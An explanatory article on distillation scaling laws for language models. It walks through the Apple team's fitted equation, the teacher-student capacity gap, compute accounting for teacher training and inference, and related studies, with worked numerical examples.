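# Distillation scaling laws: predicting a student model's performance from its teacher and the compute spent

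## What distillation is and how a model's loss is predicted

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Developers of language models use it mainly to make small models that cost little to run and perform better than their size would suggest. A distillation scaling law is an equation that predicts the student's performance from its size, the amount of text it trains on and the quality of the teacher. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple fitted such an equation in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) and used it to work out when distillation is a better use of computing power than ordinary training. Their equation builds on an older one for models trained without a teacher.

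### Loss, size, data and compute

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words and word fragments. Given the tokens so far, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Ordinary training, called supervised training, runs the model over real text and adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside the network) to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next.

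Cross-entropy, usually just called the loss, measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It is the average, over many tokens, of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is in nats because the logarithm is natural. The loss on a token is 0.69 nats if p is 0.5, 2.30 if p is 0.1, and 0 if p is 1.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave the standard estimate of training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). When a model with N parameters reads one token, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass takes about 2N FLOPs. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about 4N. Training therefore takes about 6N FLOPs per token, or 6ND for D tokens. For example, training a model with 1 billion parameters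 on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Running the finished model uses only the forward pass, at about 2N FLOPs per token. This estimate omits some of the computation needed to attend to long contexts. The omission matters most in small models, so Busbridge and colleagues use a corrected count.

### The supervised scaling law

Loss falls smoothly and predictably as models and datasets grow. Busbridge and colleagues write the relation as

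L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because text itself is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on only D tokens. The exponents α and β set how quickly these penalties shrink as N and D grow, and the outer exponent γ applies to their sum. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) used the same form with γ fixed at 1. The Apple team estimated γ from the data instead and got a noticeably better fit.

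From 73 training runs on C4, a collection of English web text, Busbridge and colleagues estimated E = 1.22, A = 3355, B = 18186, α = 0.408, β = 0.431 and γ = 0.452. The values hold for that dataset and setup, not for language models in general, but they show how the equation behaves:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (6ND) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.37 |
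| 1 billion | 200 billion | 200 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 2.20 |
| 1 billion | 2 trillion | 2,000 | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.13 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 20 | 1.2 × 10²² | 1.97 |

For the small model, the first tenfold increase in data lowers the loss by 0.17 nats and the second by only 0.07. (The 2-trillion-token row is an extrapolation, as the team's longest runs stopped at 512 billion tokens.) No amount of data brings the loss of a 1-billion-parameter model below about 2.08. The same compute lowers the loss much more in the last row, where it is used for a larger model as well as more data.

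Compute-optimal training means choosing N and D to get the lowest loss for a fixed compute budget. With 6ND held constant, the loss is lowest where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, which is where the same small percentage increase in N or D would lower the loss equally. Since α and β are nearly the same, N and D should grow at nearly the same rate as the budget increases. Hoffmann and colleagues reached this conclusion by training over 400 models. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier recommended using ten times more compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times more data. To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an existing model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, compared with Gopher's 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks.

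Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb called the Chinchilla ratio. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ratio is a calibration, not a universal constant. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the fit, cites evidence that the optimal ratio is lower with better data. Still, the Apple coefficients give a similar optimum of about 19 tokens per parameter for 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

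Yet developers routinely train small models far past that point. The Chinchilla ratio minimizes only training compute, but a popular model also processes billions of tokens a day after training, at 2N FLOPs each. In the table, the 1-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens performs worse than the 10-billion-parameter model and took as much compute to train, but it needs only a tenth of the compute for each token it processes afterwards. Google DeepMind's Gemma team, in *Gemma 2* (2024), trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, about fifty times the Chinchilla amount. The team also noted diminishing returns, with the latest small models needing up to 15 trillion tokens to improve on the state of the art by a percent or two. Distillation attracted interest as a way for small models to learn more from each token.

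### What a teacher adds

Suppose the training text reads "She poured the coffee into the mug" and the vocabulary has only four tokens. Supervised training gives the student one right answer, "mug". A teacher given the same words supplies a probability for every token. The last two columns show how much each target pushes the student's logits up or down, which is the target minus the student's current probability.

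| Next token | Actual text | Teacher | Student now | Push from actual text | Push from teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0 | 0.55 | 0.40 | −0.40 | +0.15 |
| mug | 1 | 0.35 | 0.20 | +0.80 | +0.15 |
| sink | 0 | 0.09 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.11 |
| moon | 0 | 0.01 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.19 |

Training on the actual text lowers the probability of "cup" more than that of "moon", although "cup" would also have been a good word. This noise averages out over millions of sentences, but the teacher's target is much less noisy from the start. It also carries information about the wrong answers, such as that "sink" is unlikely and "moon" is absurd. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews both explanations for why distillation helps, along with a third, that soft targets keep the student from becoming overconfident. There is no settled explanation.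 The teacher's probabilities are only estimates, however, and the student learns their errors too.

The distillation loss replaces the single right answer in the cross-entropy formula with the teacher's distribution:

distillation loss = −τ² Σ p(a) ln q(a)

The sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary, where p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. In the example, with τ = 1, the sum is 1.23 nats. Its minimum is 0.96 nats, reached when the student matches the teacher exactly.

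The temperature τ divides both models' logits before softmax. A high temperature flattens the distributions, so unlikely tokens count for more. At τ = 2, the teacher's probability for "moon" rises from 1% to about 6%. The factor τ² keeps the training signal roughly the same size as the temperature changes.

Developers can also blend the two kinds of target with a mixing weight λ between 0 and 1:

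student's training loss = (1 − λ) × next-token loss + λ × distillation loss

At λ = 0 this is supervised training, and at λ = 1 the student learns from the teacher alone. Busbridge and colleagues also add a small third term for numerical stability. They ran their main experiments at λ = 1 and temperature τ = 1. In their checks, temperatures above 3 or below 1 made students worse, while any λ above 0.5 worked about equally well unless the teacher was particularly weak. They always judged students by cross-entropy on real text rather than by closeness to the teacher.

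### Three practices under one name

The procedure described so far is distillation pretraining, in which the text comes from an ordinary training corpus and the student learns to match the teacher's full distribution at each token. This requires access to the teacher's probabilities. With the Apple team's vocabulary of 32,168 tokens, a single distribution takes about 129 kilobytes, so some developers keep only the probabilities of the most likely tokens. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes small models for phones and laptops, pretrained with both next-token prediction and such a truncated target from a 7-billion-parameter teacher.

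In sequence-level distillation, which Kim and Rush introduced in 2016, the teacher writes text and the student trains on it as if people had written it. The student still gets one answer per position, but the answer comes from the teacher. This doesn't require the teacher's probabilities, so access through a chat window or a paid API is enough. DeepSeek made the smaller versions of its R1 reasoning model this way. *Teaching What to Look For* (2026) describes an intermediate form, in which the student matches the teacher's probabilities on text the teacher wrote, if those probabilities are available.

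Both methods train the student on text written by people or other models, but in use the student has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this mismatch by having the student generate the training text while the teacher scores each token. In the version that *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) describes, the score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for the token minus the logarithm of the student's, so it is positive when the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student did. The student must keep generating new text for the teacher to score, which *Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection* (2026) counts as the method's main burden. Developers use on-policy distillation after pretraining to refine a model that can already write.

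One model can go through all three kinds of distillation, as the smaller Gemma 2 models did. They learned from a teacher's probabilities in pretraining, then from answers written mostly by a larger model, then from a teacher's judgments of their own output. The Apple law is based only on experiments with distillation pretraining. Busbridge and colleagues expected their broader findings to hold for sequence-level distillation but wrote that they could not be sure.

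### The conflicting evidence before 2025

By 2024 several developers had reported gains from distillation. The Gemma team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens twice, once from scratch and once with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, and the average score on three benchmarks rose from 60.3 to 67.7 with the teacher. Loss also fell by roughly a tenth of a nat for students of 200 million, 400 million and 1 billion parameters. These comparisons gave both versions the same number of tokens but did not count the compute used by the teacher.

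In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues at NVIDIA cut parts out of a 15-billion-parameter model and retrained what remained, using the original as teacher. The resulting Minitron models, with about 8 and 4 billion parameters, needed up to 40 times fewer training tokens than models trained from scratch, and training the whole family of three took 1.8 times less compute. It is unclear how much of these savings came from distillation, because the students began with most of their teacher's knowledge. After training on 1.8 billion tokens, the pruned 8-billion-parameter models had losses between 2.05 and 2.16, while one that started from random parameters had a loss of 3.95.

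In *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2024), Apple credited distillation with gains of about 5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for its 3-billion-parameter phone model. Apple also started that model from a pruned larger one, and trained it on a blend of the actual token and the teacher's most likely token instead of the teacher's full distribution. Distillation did not help in a later stage of pretraining.

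Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), by contrast, saw no gain in *MobileLLM* when they distilled Llama 2 7B into models of 125 and 350 million parameters at Meta. Distillation made training 2.6 to 3.2 times slower, and accuracy was "comparable or inferior". Busbridge and colleagues cite this as a finding that distillation makes models worse, which is somewhat stronger than the original wording. The gap in size between teacher and student cannot fully explain the result, since Gemma's 200-million-parameter student gained from a teacher 35 times its size. For a later model in the same line, however, *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (2025) gives an average score of 53.74 with distillation and 49.31 without, after shortening the distillation run to offset the teacher's compute.

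The studies differed in their teachers, data, starting points and accounting methods, so nobody could tell which difference mattered. Choosing the strongest available teacher was not a safe rule, because past some point a better teacher produces a worse student, an effect known as the capacity gap. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues found that the best teacher size grows roughly in line with the student's, but their finding did not cover how long to train either model or how much compute the teacher would need. A developer with a fixed compute budget had to decide, largely by trial and error, whether to distill at all, how large the teacher should be, and how many tokens to train each model on.

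## The equation, the experiments behind it and the limits of a strong teacher

### The experiments

A student's loss could depend on four quantities: its size N_S, its training tokens D_S, the teacher's size N_T and the teacher's training tokens D_T. Developers usually give larger models more data, so these quantities rise together in ordinary training runs and a fit cannot separate their effects. Busbridge and colleagues therefore designed three families of runs, with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion training tokens. In two of the families, either the teacher or the student follows an "IsoFLOP" design, in which the compute budget is fixed, so a larger model trains on fewer tokens.

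| Teachers | Students | What the runs reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Six, from 198 million to 7.75 billion parameters, at the Chinchilla ratio | Various sizes at each of four fixed compute budgets | How the student's size and tokens affect its loss |
| Various sizes at each of four fixed compute budgets | Four, from 198 million to 1.82 billion parameters, at the Chinchilla ratio | How the teacher's size and tokens affect the student's loss |
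| Ten, at the Chinchilla ratio | Five sizes, each with at least four ratios of tokens to parameters | How losses vary over the widest range, including the capacity gap |

The team kept everything else as constant as possible, with λ and the temperature both fixed at 1. All models had the same proportions, and a technique for scaling the network's internal settings let the team use one learning rate at every size. Teachers trained on one half of C4 and students on the other. Each half has about 90 billion tokens, so a 512-billion-token run goes through its half almost six times. Earlier research found that up to four passes over C4 do almost no harm in supervised training, but the team could not be sure this holds for distillation.

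The final equation is based on 697 distillation runs and the 73 supervised runs used for the older law. Its predictions are within about 1% of the measured losses, or roughly 0.02 nats. When fitted only to students with losses above 2.3, it predicted the results of students with lower losses with similar accuracy.

In the runs with varied teachers, the results for all four teacher budgets fell on one smooth curve for each student when student loss was plotted against the teacher's loss, L_T. The teacher's size and training tokens therefore matter only through the loss they produce, which greatly simplifies the equation. The supervised law predicts a loss of about 2.20 for both a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens and a 2.4-billion-parameter model trained on 48 billion tokens. They should be equally good teachers, although the smaller one takes less compute to run.

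### The equation term by term

The distillation scaling law is

L_S = L_T + (1/L_T^c₀) × [1 + (L_T/(d₁ L_sup))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A′/N_S^α′ + B′/D_S^β′)^γ′

L_S is the student's loss. The supervised law gives L_sup, the loss that the same student would reach in supervised training on the same number of tokens.

The equation starts from L_T because a student that imitated its teacher perfectly would have the teacher's loss. Everything after the plus sign is a penalty for imperfect imitation, and it is the product of three factors:

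| Factor | Fitted coefficients | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1/L_T^c₀ | c₀ = 2.549 | Raises the penalty as the teacher improves |
| [1 + (L_T/(d₁ L_sup))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) | c₁ = 522.6, f₁ = 0.090, d₁ = 1.315 | Removes most of the penalty when the teacher is weak for this student |
| (A′/N_S^α′ + B′/D_S^β′)^γ′ | A′ = 2243, B′ = 24181, α′ = 0.321, β′ = 0.637, γ′ = 0.764 | Lowers the penalty for larger students and longer training |

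The middle factor lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 0 when the teacher is much worse than the student could become by itself, so the student copies the teacher almost exactly, and close to 1 when the teacher is much better, so the penalty applies in full. Busbridge and colleagues interpret d₁ as the value of L_T/L_sup at which the behavior changes, but c₁ is so large that most of the change happens at lower ratios. The factor has already fallen to 0.5 at a ratio of 0.90 and to 0.01 at 1.07.

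The team chose this form to meet three requirements. A student with unlimited capability should be able to match any teacher, a teacher that guesses at random should produce a student that also guesses at random, and past some point a better teacher should make the student worse. The form is a flexible curve that gives sensible results at the extremes, and nobody has derived it from a theory of how networks learn.

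### A worked example

Take a student with 1.82 billion parameters and 36.4 billion training tokens, which is the Chinchilla ratio. Supervised training would give it a loss of 2.25. For a teacher with a loss of 2.0, the three factors are 0.171, 0.549 and 1.948. Their product is 0.18, so the predicted student loss is 2.18. Other teachers give these results:

| Teacher's loss | Middle factor | Imitation penalty | Predicted student loss |
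|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 2.40 |
| 2.2 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 2.25 |
| 2.0 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 2.18 |
| 1.7 (extrapolated) | 0.91 | 0.46 | 2.16 |
| 1.5 (extrapolated) | 0.98 | 0.68 | 2.18 |
| 1.3 (extrapolated) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.29 |

A teacher with a loss of 2.4 makes this student worse than supervised training would, and one with a loss of 2.2 makes no difference. Lowering the teacher's loss further improves the student until L_T reaches about 1.7. Below that, the penalty grows faster than the teacher's loss falls, so the student's loss rises again.

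The last three rows are extrapolations beyond the experimental evidence. A 7.75-billion-parameter teacher at the Chinchilla ratio has a loss of about 2.00, and the supervised law predicts a loss of about 1.89 even for a 12.6-billion-parameter model trained on 512 billion tokens. A loss of 1.3 is close to 1.22, the estimated minimum for any model on this text. The curve is also very flat near its lowest point, where predictions for teacher losses between 2.0 and 1.5 differ by less than 0.03 nats, about the size of the law's typical error. For this student, the experiments support the advice to use a better teacher, and only the equation implies that the advice eventually fails.

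Longer training helps mainly by lowering L_sup, which makes the same teacher weaker relative to the student and shrinks the middle factor. The direct effect is small, since the token term contributes only 0.005 to a sum of 2.39 in the last factor. With the teacher loss at 2.0, training on ten times as many tokens lowers the predicted student loss from 2.18 to 2.09.

### Why a better teacher can produce a worse student

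For a small student with plenty of data, the turning point falls within the range of teachers tested. According to the equation, the best teacher for a 198-million-parameter student trained on 128 billion tokens has a loss of about 2.2, similar to that of the 2.4-billion-parameter model above. Replacing it with the 7.75-billion-parameter teacher raises the student's predicted loss from 2.45 to 2.47. The difference is small, but the measured losses in the third family of runs also began to rise as teachers improved. In every case, a better teacher left a larger gap between its probabilities and the student's.

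This is the capacity gap. The equation compares L_T with L_sup, which both depend on training tokens as well as parameters, so a teacher can become too strong for its student by training longer without getting larger. The 2023 finding by Zhang and colleagues that the best teacher size grows in line with the student's is a special case that applies when every teacher has a compute-optimal amount of training.

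Busbridge and colleagues explain the effect with kernel regression, a simple setting in which a model approximates a target by adding up fixed building blocks with adjustable weights. The teacher can use more blocks than the student. Each model's weights have a limited norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). If the correct weights exceed this limit, the teacher does best by shrinking them all by the same proportion. A teacher with more blocks gets closer to the target overall, but each of its weights is smaller. The student copies these reduced weights for the blocks it has and cannot use the others.

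Suppose the target consists of four blocks, each with a weight of 1. The student can use only the first two, and the norm limit is √2 for both models. The error is the square root of the summed squared differences from the correct weights:

| Blocks available to the teacher | Teacher's weight on each | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
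| 3 | 0.82 | 1.05 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 1.47 |

The teacher improves with each row, but the student does best when the teacher has the same two blocks. With the four-block teacher, the student learns a weight of 0.71, even though it could have used the correct weight of 1.

Language models have no explicit limit of this kind, so the argument is an analogy. The team also found the U-shape in small neural networks on an artificial task that mixed easy and hard cases. A student got better and then worse as its teacher became wider. This also happened when only the teacher's training data increased and its width stayed fixed, which is direct evidence that size alone does not cause the gap. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026), a related theoretical analysis, argues that a student of limited capacity can move closer to its teacher without getting better at the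 task.

### Students that beat their teachers

The imitation penalty is always positive, so the equation can never predict a student with a lower loss than its teacher. In the experiments, however, students larger than their teacher outperformed it when they had enough compute, for teachers of up to 2.72 billion parameters.

The student's advantage over its teacher was temporary, and its loss rose again toward the teacher's as the number of distillation tokens increased further. Busbridge and colleagues point out that a larger student can represent whatever its teacher has learned, so with enough examples it copies the teacher's errors too. This explains why the student's loss approaches the teacher's, but not how the student first outperformed the teacher.

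The equation's errors in these cases are probably small, since the overall fit is so close. The cases still matter in practice because a developer training a new model often has only an older, weaker one to use as a teacher.

### A test with other data and weaker teachers

In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained 24 teachers, using four sizes from 0.7 to 8 billion parameters and six amounts of data from 10 to 300 billion tokens. The student had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Its training loss combined the teacher's targets with the actual next token, using a mixing weight λ. Lu and Liu tried six values of λ and reported the best result for each teacher and type of evaluation.

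They compared each student with one trained without a teacher, in three ways. In-domain perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss on unseen FineWeb-Edu text, so a 4% improvement corresponds to about 0.04 nats. Out-of-distribution perplexity covers 11 other collections, including code, mathematics and court cases. Downstream accuracy is the average over 15 multiple-choice benchmarks. Three of the teachers happened to have nearly the same in-domain perplexity, which allows a direct check of the claim that only the teacher's loss matters:

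| Teacher | Teacher's perplexity | In-domain gain | Out-of-distribution gain | Downstream gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 10.2 | 3.3% | 7.6% | 4.3% |
| 3.8 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens | 10.3 | 3.0% | 6.1% | 3.4% |
| 8 billion parameters, 30 billion tokens | 10.0 | 3.2% | 5.4% | 4.3% |

The three teachers produced almost equal in-domain gains, as the Apple law implies. Across all the teachers, in-domain gains followed the teacher's loss regardless of the teacher's size, most clearly when λ was high. This pattern did not hold on other kinds of text, where the small teacher with the most training was clearly the best of the three. Lu and Liu attribute this to the wider range of text it had seen. Gains were generally larger outside the training domain, reaching 8.9% compared with 4.3% within it. A developer who chooses a teacher by its in-domain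 loss could therefore overlook a better one.

One teacher had the same size and number of training tokens as the student and differed only in its random seed. It improved the student's in-domain perplexity by 1.0% with λ at 0.4, but made it 5.9% worse with pure distillation (λ = 1). The Apple equation is consistent with the second result. In the worked example, it predicts a student loss of 2.28 from a teacher with a loss of 2.25, which equals the student's own supervised loss. Even a teacher with 0.7 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens of training raised downstream accuracy by 1.3%, although it slightly worsened both kinds of perplexity. Only the two weakest teachers, which had 0.7 and 1.7 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens of training, worsened all three measures. With the strongest teachers, pure distillation was nearly as good as the best mixture. The Apple law is therefore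 a reasonable guide for strong teachers, but it underestimates how useful weak ones can be.

The evidence that very strong teachers do harm is less firm. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the downstream gain was 4.3% with 1.7 billion parameters, 3.5% with 3.8 billion and 2.8% with 8 billion. These gains are relative to an accuracy of about 40%, so the largest and smallest differ by roughly 0.6 percentage points. When Lu and Liu chose a single λ for all the evaluations, the gains became 3.2%, 2.8% and 2.8%. The in-domain gains were 3.3%, 4.3% and 4.0%, which looks more like leveling off than a clear reversal. For the largest teacher, however, training on 300 billion tokens instead of 30 billion lowered the downstream gain from 4.3% to 2.8%, which fits the idea that training alone can make a teacher too strong. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes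 a comparable limit on useful teacher strength.

### Does the student learn from the teacher at all?

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, question whether distillation transfers much knowledge. They trained over 4,000 models on images, audio and text, and in some runs replaced the teacher with a target that gave every answer the same probability. This uniform target often improved accuracy and loss more than a real teacher did, which suggests that distillation works partly by discouraging overconfidence. When students did come to resemble their teachers, they picked up the teachers' mistakes more than the teachers' correct answers.

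Lu and Liu reached a different conclusion by comparing predictions token by token. Distillation improved perplexity by 0–1% on tokens that were easy for the model trained without a teacher and by about 4–12% on the hardest ones. A general softening of the targets should instead help most on easy tokens. Perplexity also improved by 30–40% on tokens where only the teacher had the right answer among its ten most likely, and worsened by 55–65% where only the model trained without a teacher did. Some of this contrast comes from how they sorted the tokens, because even a second model trained without a teacher would tend to do better where the first had failed and worse where it had succeeded. The difference between easy and hard tokens is stronger evidence. It is also more relevant to pretraining than the results of Mason-Williams and colleagues, whose language experiments used very small models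 and a small collection of Shakespeare's writing. Overconfidence is a greater danger in that setting than in a single pass over 50 billion tokens.

### What the loss leaves out

Busbridge and colleagues fitted and tested their law on a single dataset, English C4. Scores on standard English-language tests of common sense and reading closely followed the loss. But most of the models scored near chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and the team attributed this to C4 being unsuitable for teaching such skills. The experiments therefore could not show how a teacher affects broad knowledge or mathematical reasoning. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) also warns that developers cannot assume the capacity gap works the same way when students learn from written reasoning.

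## When distillation beats supervised training

### Counting the teacher's compute

A distilled student costs more to train than a supervised student on the same tokens, because someone has to train the teacher and run it. Busbridge and colleagues estimate the total as

total FLOPs ≈ 3F(N_S)D_S + a × F(N_T)D_S + b × 3F(N_T)D_T

F(N) is the compute for one forward pass of an N-parameter model on one token, which is about 2N. The first term is student training, about 6N_S D_S. The second is teacher inference, about 2N_T D_S, since the teacher processes every token the student trains on. The third is teacher training, about 6N_T D_T. The switches a and b are each 1 if the corresponding term counts toward the budget and 0 if it doesn't. Values in between can represent compute shared among several students.

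Setting each switch to 0 or 1 gives four scenarios. For each, the team used the scaling law to search for the student tokens, teacher size and teacher tokens that give a student of fixed size the lowest loss. They then compared the result with supervised training on the same total compute.

| Costs counted besides student training | Typical situation | Compared with supervised training | Best teacher |
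|---|---|---|---|
| None ("best case") | The teacher exists and its outputs are already stored | Better up to a threshold | Any size, as long as its loss suits the student |
| Teacher inference | The teacher exists but has to be run | Better up to a threshold | Small and overtrained |
| Teacher training | A new teacher, with stored outputs | Never better | Compute-optimal |
| Both | A new teacher for a single student | Never better | Compute-optimal at small budgets, overtrained at large ones |

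The best teacher depends on which compute is counted, because the student's loss depends on the teacher's loss and not on the teacher's size. If only the teacher's inference counts, a small teacher trained for a very long time reaches a given loss with the least compute. The optimal number of teacher tokens was always the search's upper limit of 10¹⁷, which is far more text than exists, so real savings here will be smaller than the calculated ones. If only teacher training counts, running a large teacher adds nothing to the compute total, and the ordinary compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters is best.

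When both costs count, the answer depends on the budget. With a small budget the student trains on few tokens, so inference is cheap and the teacher should be close to compute-optimal. As the budget grows, inference becomes the larger concern. The best teacher size levels off slightly above the student's, and extra teacher compute goes into longer training instead. The team summarizes how to divide the budget in this scenario as follows:

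| Student size | Total compute | Best use of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 3 billion parameters | Up to about 10²¹ FLOPs | Mostly teacher training |
| Up to about 3 billion parameters | Above about 10²⁵ FLOPs | Student training and teacher inference equally, with much less for teacher training |
| Above about 10 billion parameters | Up to about 10²¹ FLOPs | Mostly student training |
| Above about 10 billion parameters | Above about 10²⁵ FLOPs | Equal shares for student training, teacher inference and teacher training |

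These are rough trends. For example, student training and teacher inference would use exactly equal compute only if the teacher were three times the student's size.

### A worked comparison

Take the 1.82-billion-parameter student from the earlier example, trained on 36.4 billion tokens, and the 7.75-billion-parameter teacher, trained on 155 billion. Both have 20 tokens per parameter. With F(N) = 2N, student training takes 4.0 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, teacher inference 5.6 × 10²⁰ and teacher training 7.2 × 10²¹. The teacher's loss is about 2.00, and the distilled student's predicted loss is 2.18. The table shows what supervised training of the same student would achieve with the same compute:

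| Costs counted | Total FLOPs | Supervised tokens for that compute | Supervised loss | Distilled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student training | 4.0 × 10²⁰ | 36 billion | 2.25 | 2.18 |
| Student training and teacher inference | 9.6 × 10²⁰ | 88 billion | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| Student training and teacher training | 7.6 × 10²¹ | 696 billion | 2.07 | 2.18 |
| All three | 8.2 × 10²¹ | 748 billion | 2.07 | 2.18 |

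Distillation clearly outperforms supervised training if the teacher's outputs add no compute, matches it if the developer has to run the teacher, and does much worse if the developer also has to train the teacher. The last two supervised runs are longer than any in the experiments. This setup is only an illustration and isn't the best one for any of these compute budgets.

Distillation would beat supervised training if the teacher were smaller. According to the supervised scaling law, a 3.7-billion-parameter model trained on 512 billion tokens also has a loss of about 2.00, so it should produce an equally good student. Its inference takes only 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, which brings the total to 6.7 × 10²⁰. Supervised training with that much compute would reach a loss of 2.21, which is worse than the distilled student's 2.18. But training this teacher takes 1.1 × 10²² FLOPs, over 50% more than training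 the larger one, so it is a good choice only if someone else has already trained it.

Reuse can also justify training a teacher, though it may take many students. Supervised training needs about 8.9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs to reach a loss of 2.18, so each student that learns from the 7.75-billion-parameter teacher's stored outputs saves 4.9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. It would take about 16 such students to save as much compute as was used to train the teacher and run it once. An error of 0.02 nats in the distilled loss, which is typical for the law, would change this estimate to anything from 10 to 27 students. If the developer ran the teacher again for every student, the savings would never make up for the compute used to train it. The calculation is different for a teacher that also serves customers, since its training has another purpose.

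Storing the teacher's full output distributions for 36.4 billion tokens takes 4.7 petabytes, at 129 kilobytes per token. When Busbridge and colleagues kept only the 128 most likely tokens at each position, the student's loss rose by 0.11 nats. Also giving the actual next token a 30% weight in the training loss brought the student within 0.01 nats of one trained on full distributions.

### The two conditions and the common floor

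Distillation is therefore the better use of compute only when the student's budget is below a threshold that grows with the student's size, and the teacher either already exists or has uses beyond a single student. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off between teacher quality and student training.

The threshold exists even if the teacher's compute isn't counted. With the 7.75-billion-parameter teacher and the same number of tokens for both methods, the two scaling laws predict that supervised training matches distillation at about 280 billion tokens for a 198-million-parameter student and about 500 billion for a 1.82-billion-parameter one. Training the students on that many tokens takes roughly 3 × 10²⁰ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs. These crossing points are uncertain because the curves are nearly parallel where they meet. They would occur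 at higher token counts if the teacher were chosen for each student and budget.

With unlimited data, the two methods reach the same minimum loss. The student's size, not its teacher, determines which functions it can represent. Supervised training on enough text finds the best of these functions, so distillation can only get there sooner. For the 1.82-billion-parameter student, the supervised law gives a minimum loss of 1.99. The distillation equation gives 2.00 with the ideal teacher and 2.03 with the 7.75-billion-parameter teacher, which would limit the student. Busbridge and colleagues found the same agreement for ideal teachers across students from 100 million to 100 billion parameters. The form of the equation doesn't guarantee this agreement, so it is some evidence that the law gives sensible predictions far from the data.

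"Distillation Scaling Laws" gives a similar reason for expecting supervised training to win when the compute used to train the teacher is counted. Supervised training directly minimizes the loss on real text, and it would be surprising if training a teacher first achieved this with less compute. This argument is plausible when training text is unlimited, but less so when it is scarce.

### Why small students seem to benefit more

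Larger students benefit from distillation up to larger budgets. This appears to conflict with the results for students trained on 20 tokens per parameter, where every teacher helped the 198-million-parameter student, but only teachers trained with the largest budget, 10²¹ FLOPs, helped the 1.82-billion-parameter one.

The second finding is about how good a teacher has to be. At 20 tokens per parameter, the small student trains on only 4 billion tokens, and supervised training would give it a loss of 2.79. The large student would reach 2.25. The best teachers that can be trained on the four budgets of 3 × 10¹⁹, 10²⁰, 3 × 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOPs have predicted losses of 2.54, 2.39, 2.28 and 2.16. All four losses are well below the small student's 2.79, but only the last is below the large student's 2.25.

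The first finding concerns how long a teacher helps, assuming a good enough one is available. A small model approaches its lowest achievable loss after relatively few tokens, and a teacher can add little after that. A large model keeps improving for longer, so a teacher can speed up more of its training. A large student therefore needs a stronger teacher, but can benefit from it over a much longer run.

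### How much compute distillation saves

Busbridge and colleagues also calculated how much compute distillation needs to produce a student with a given size and loss. For a 500-million-parameter student with a loss of 2.4, they report that distillation needs about three quarters of the compute and two thirds of the tokens that supervised training needs. For a 10-billion-parameter student with a loss of 2.2, it needs about half of each. In their conference slides, they put the largest savings at a factor of three.

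The paper attributes compute savings of one quarter and one half to the scenario that counts both teacher training and inference, which cannot be right. It describes the accompanying plot as showing that scenario above the break-even line for every student size, meaning that distillation takes more compute than supervised training. Under the scaling laws, the teacher must have a lower loss than the student's target. Training such a teacher would take at least about 80% of the supervised compute in the first case and 60% in the second, which exceeds the reported totals of 75% and 50% even before any student training. The savings must belong to a scenario in which the teacher already exists, but it is unclear from the text which one.

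The compute that distillation saves also depends on the target loss. As the target approaches the lowest loss the student can reach, distillation starts to require more compute than supervised training, even when the teacher's compute isn't counted. The team suggests starting with distillation and switching to supervised training later, but did not test this.

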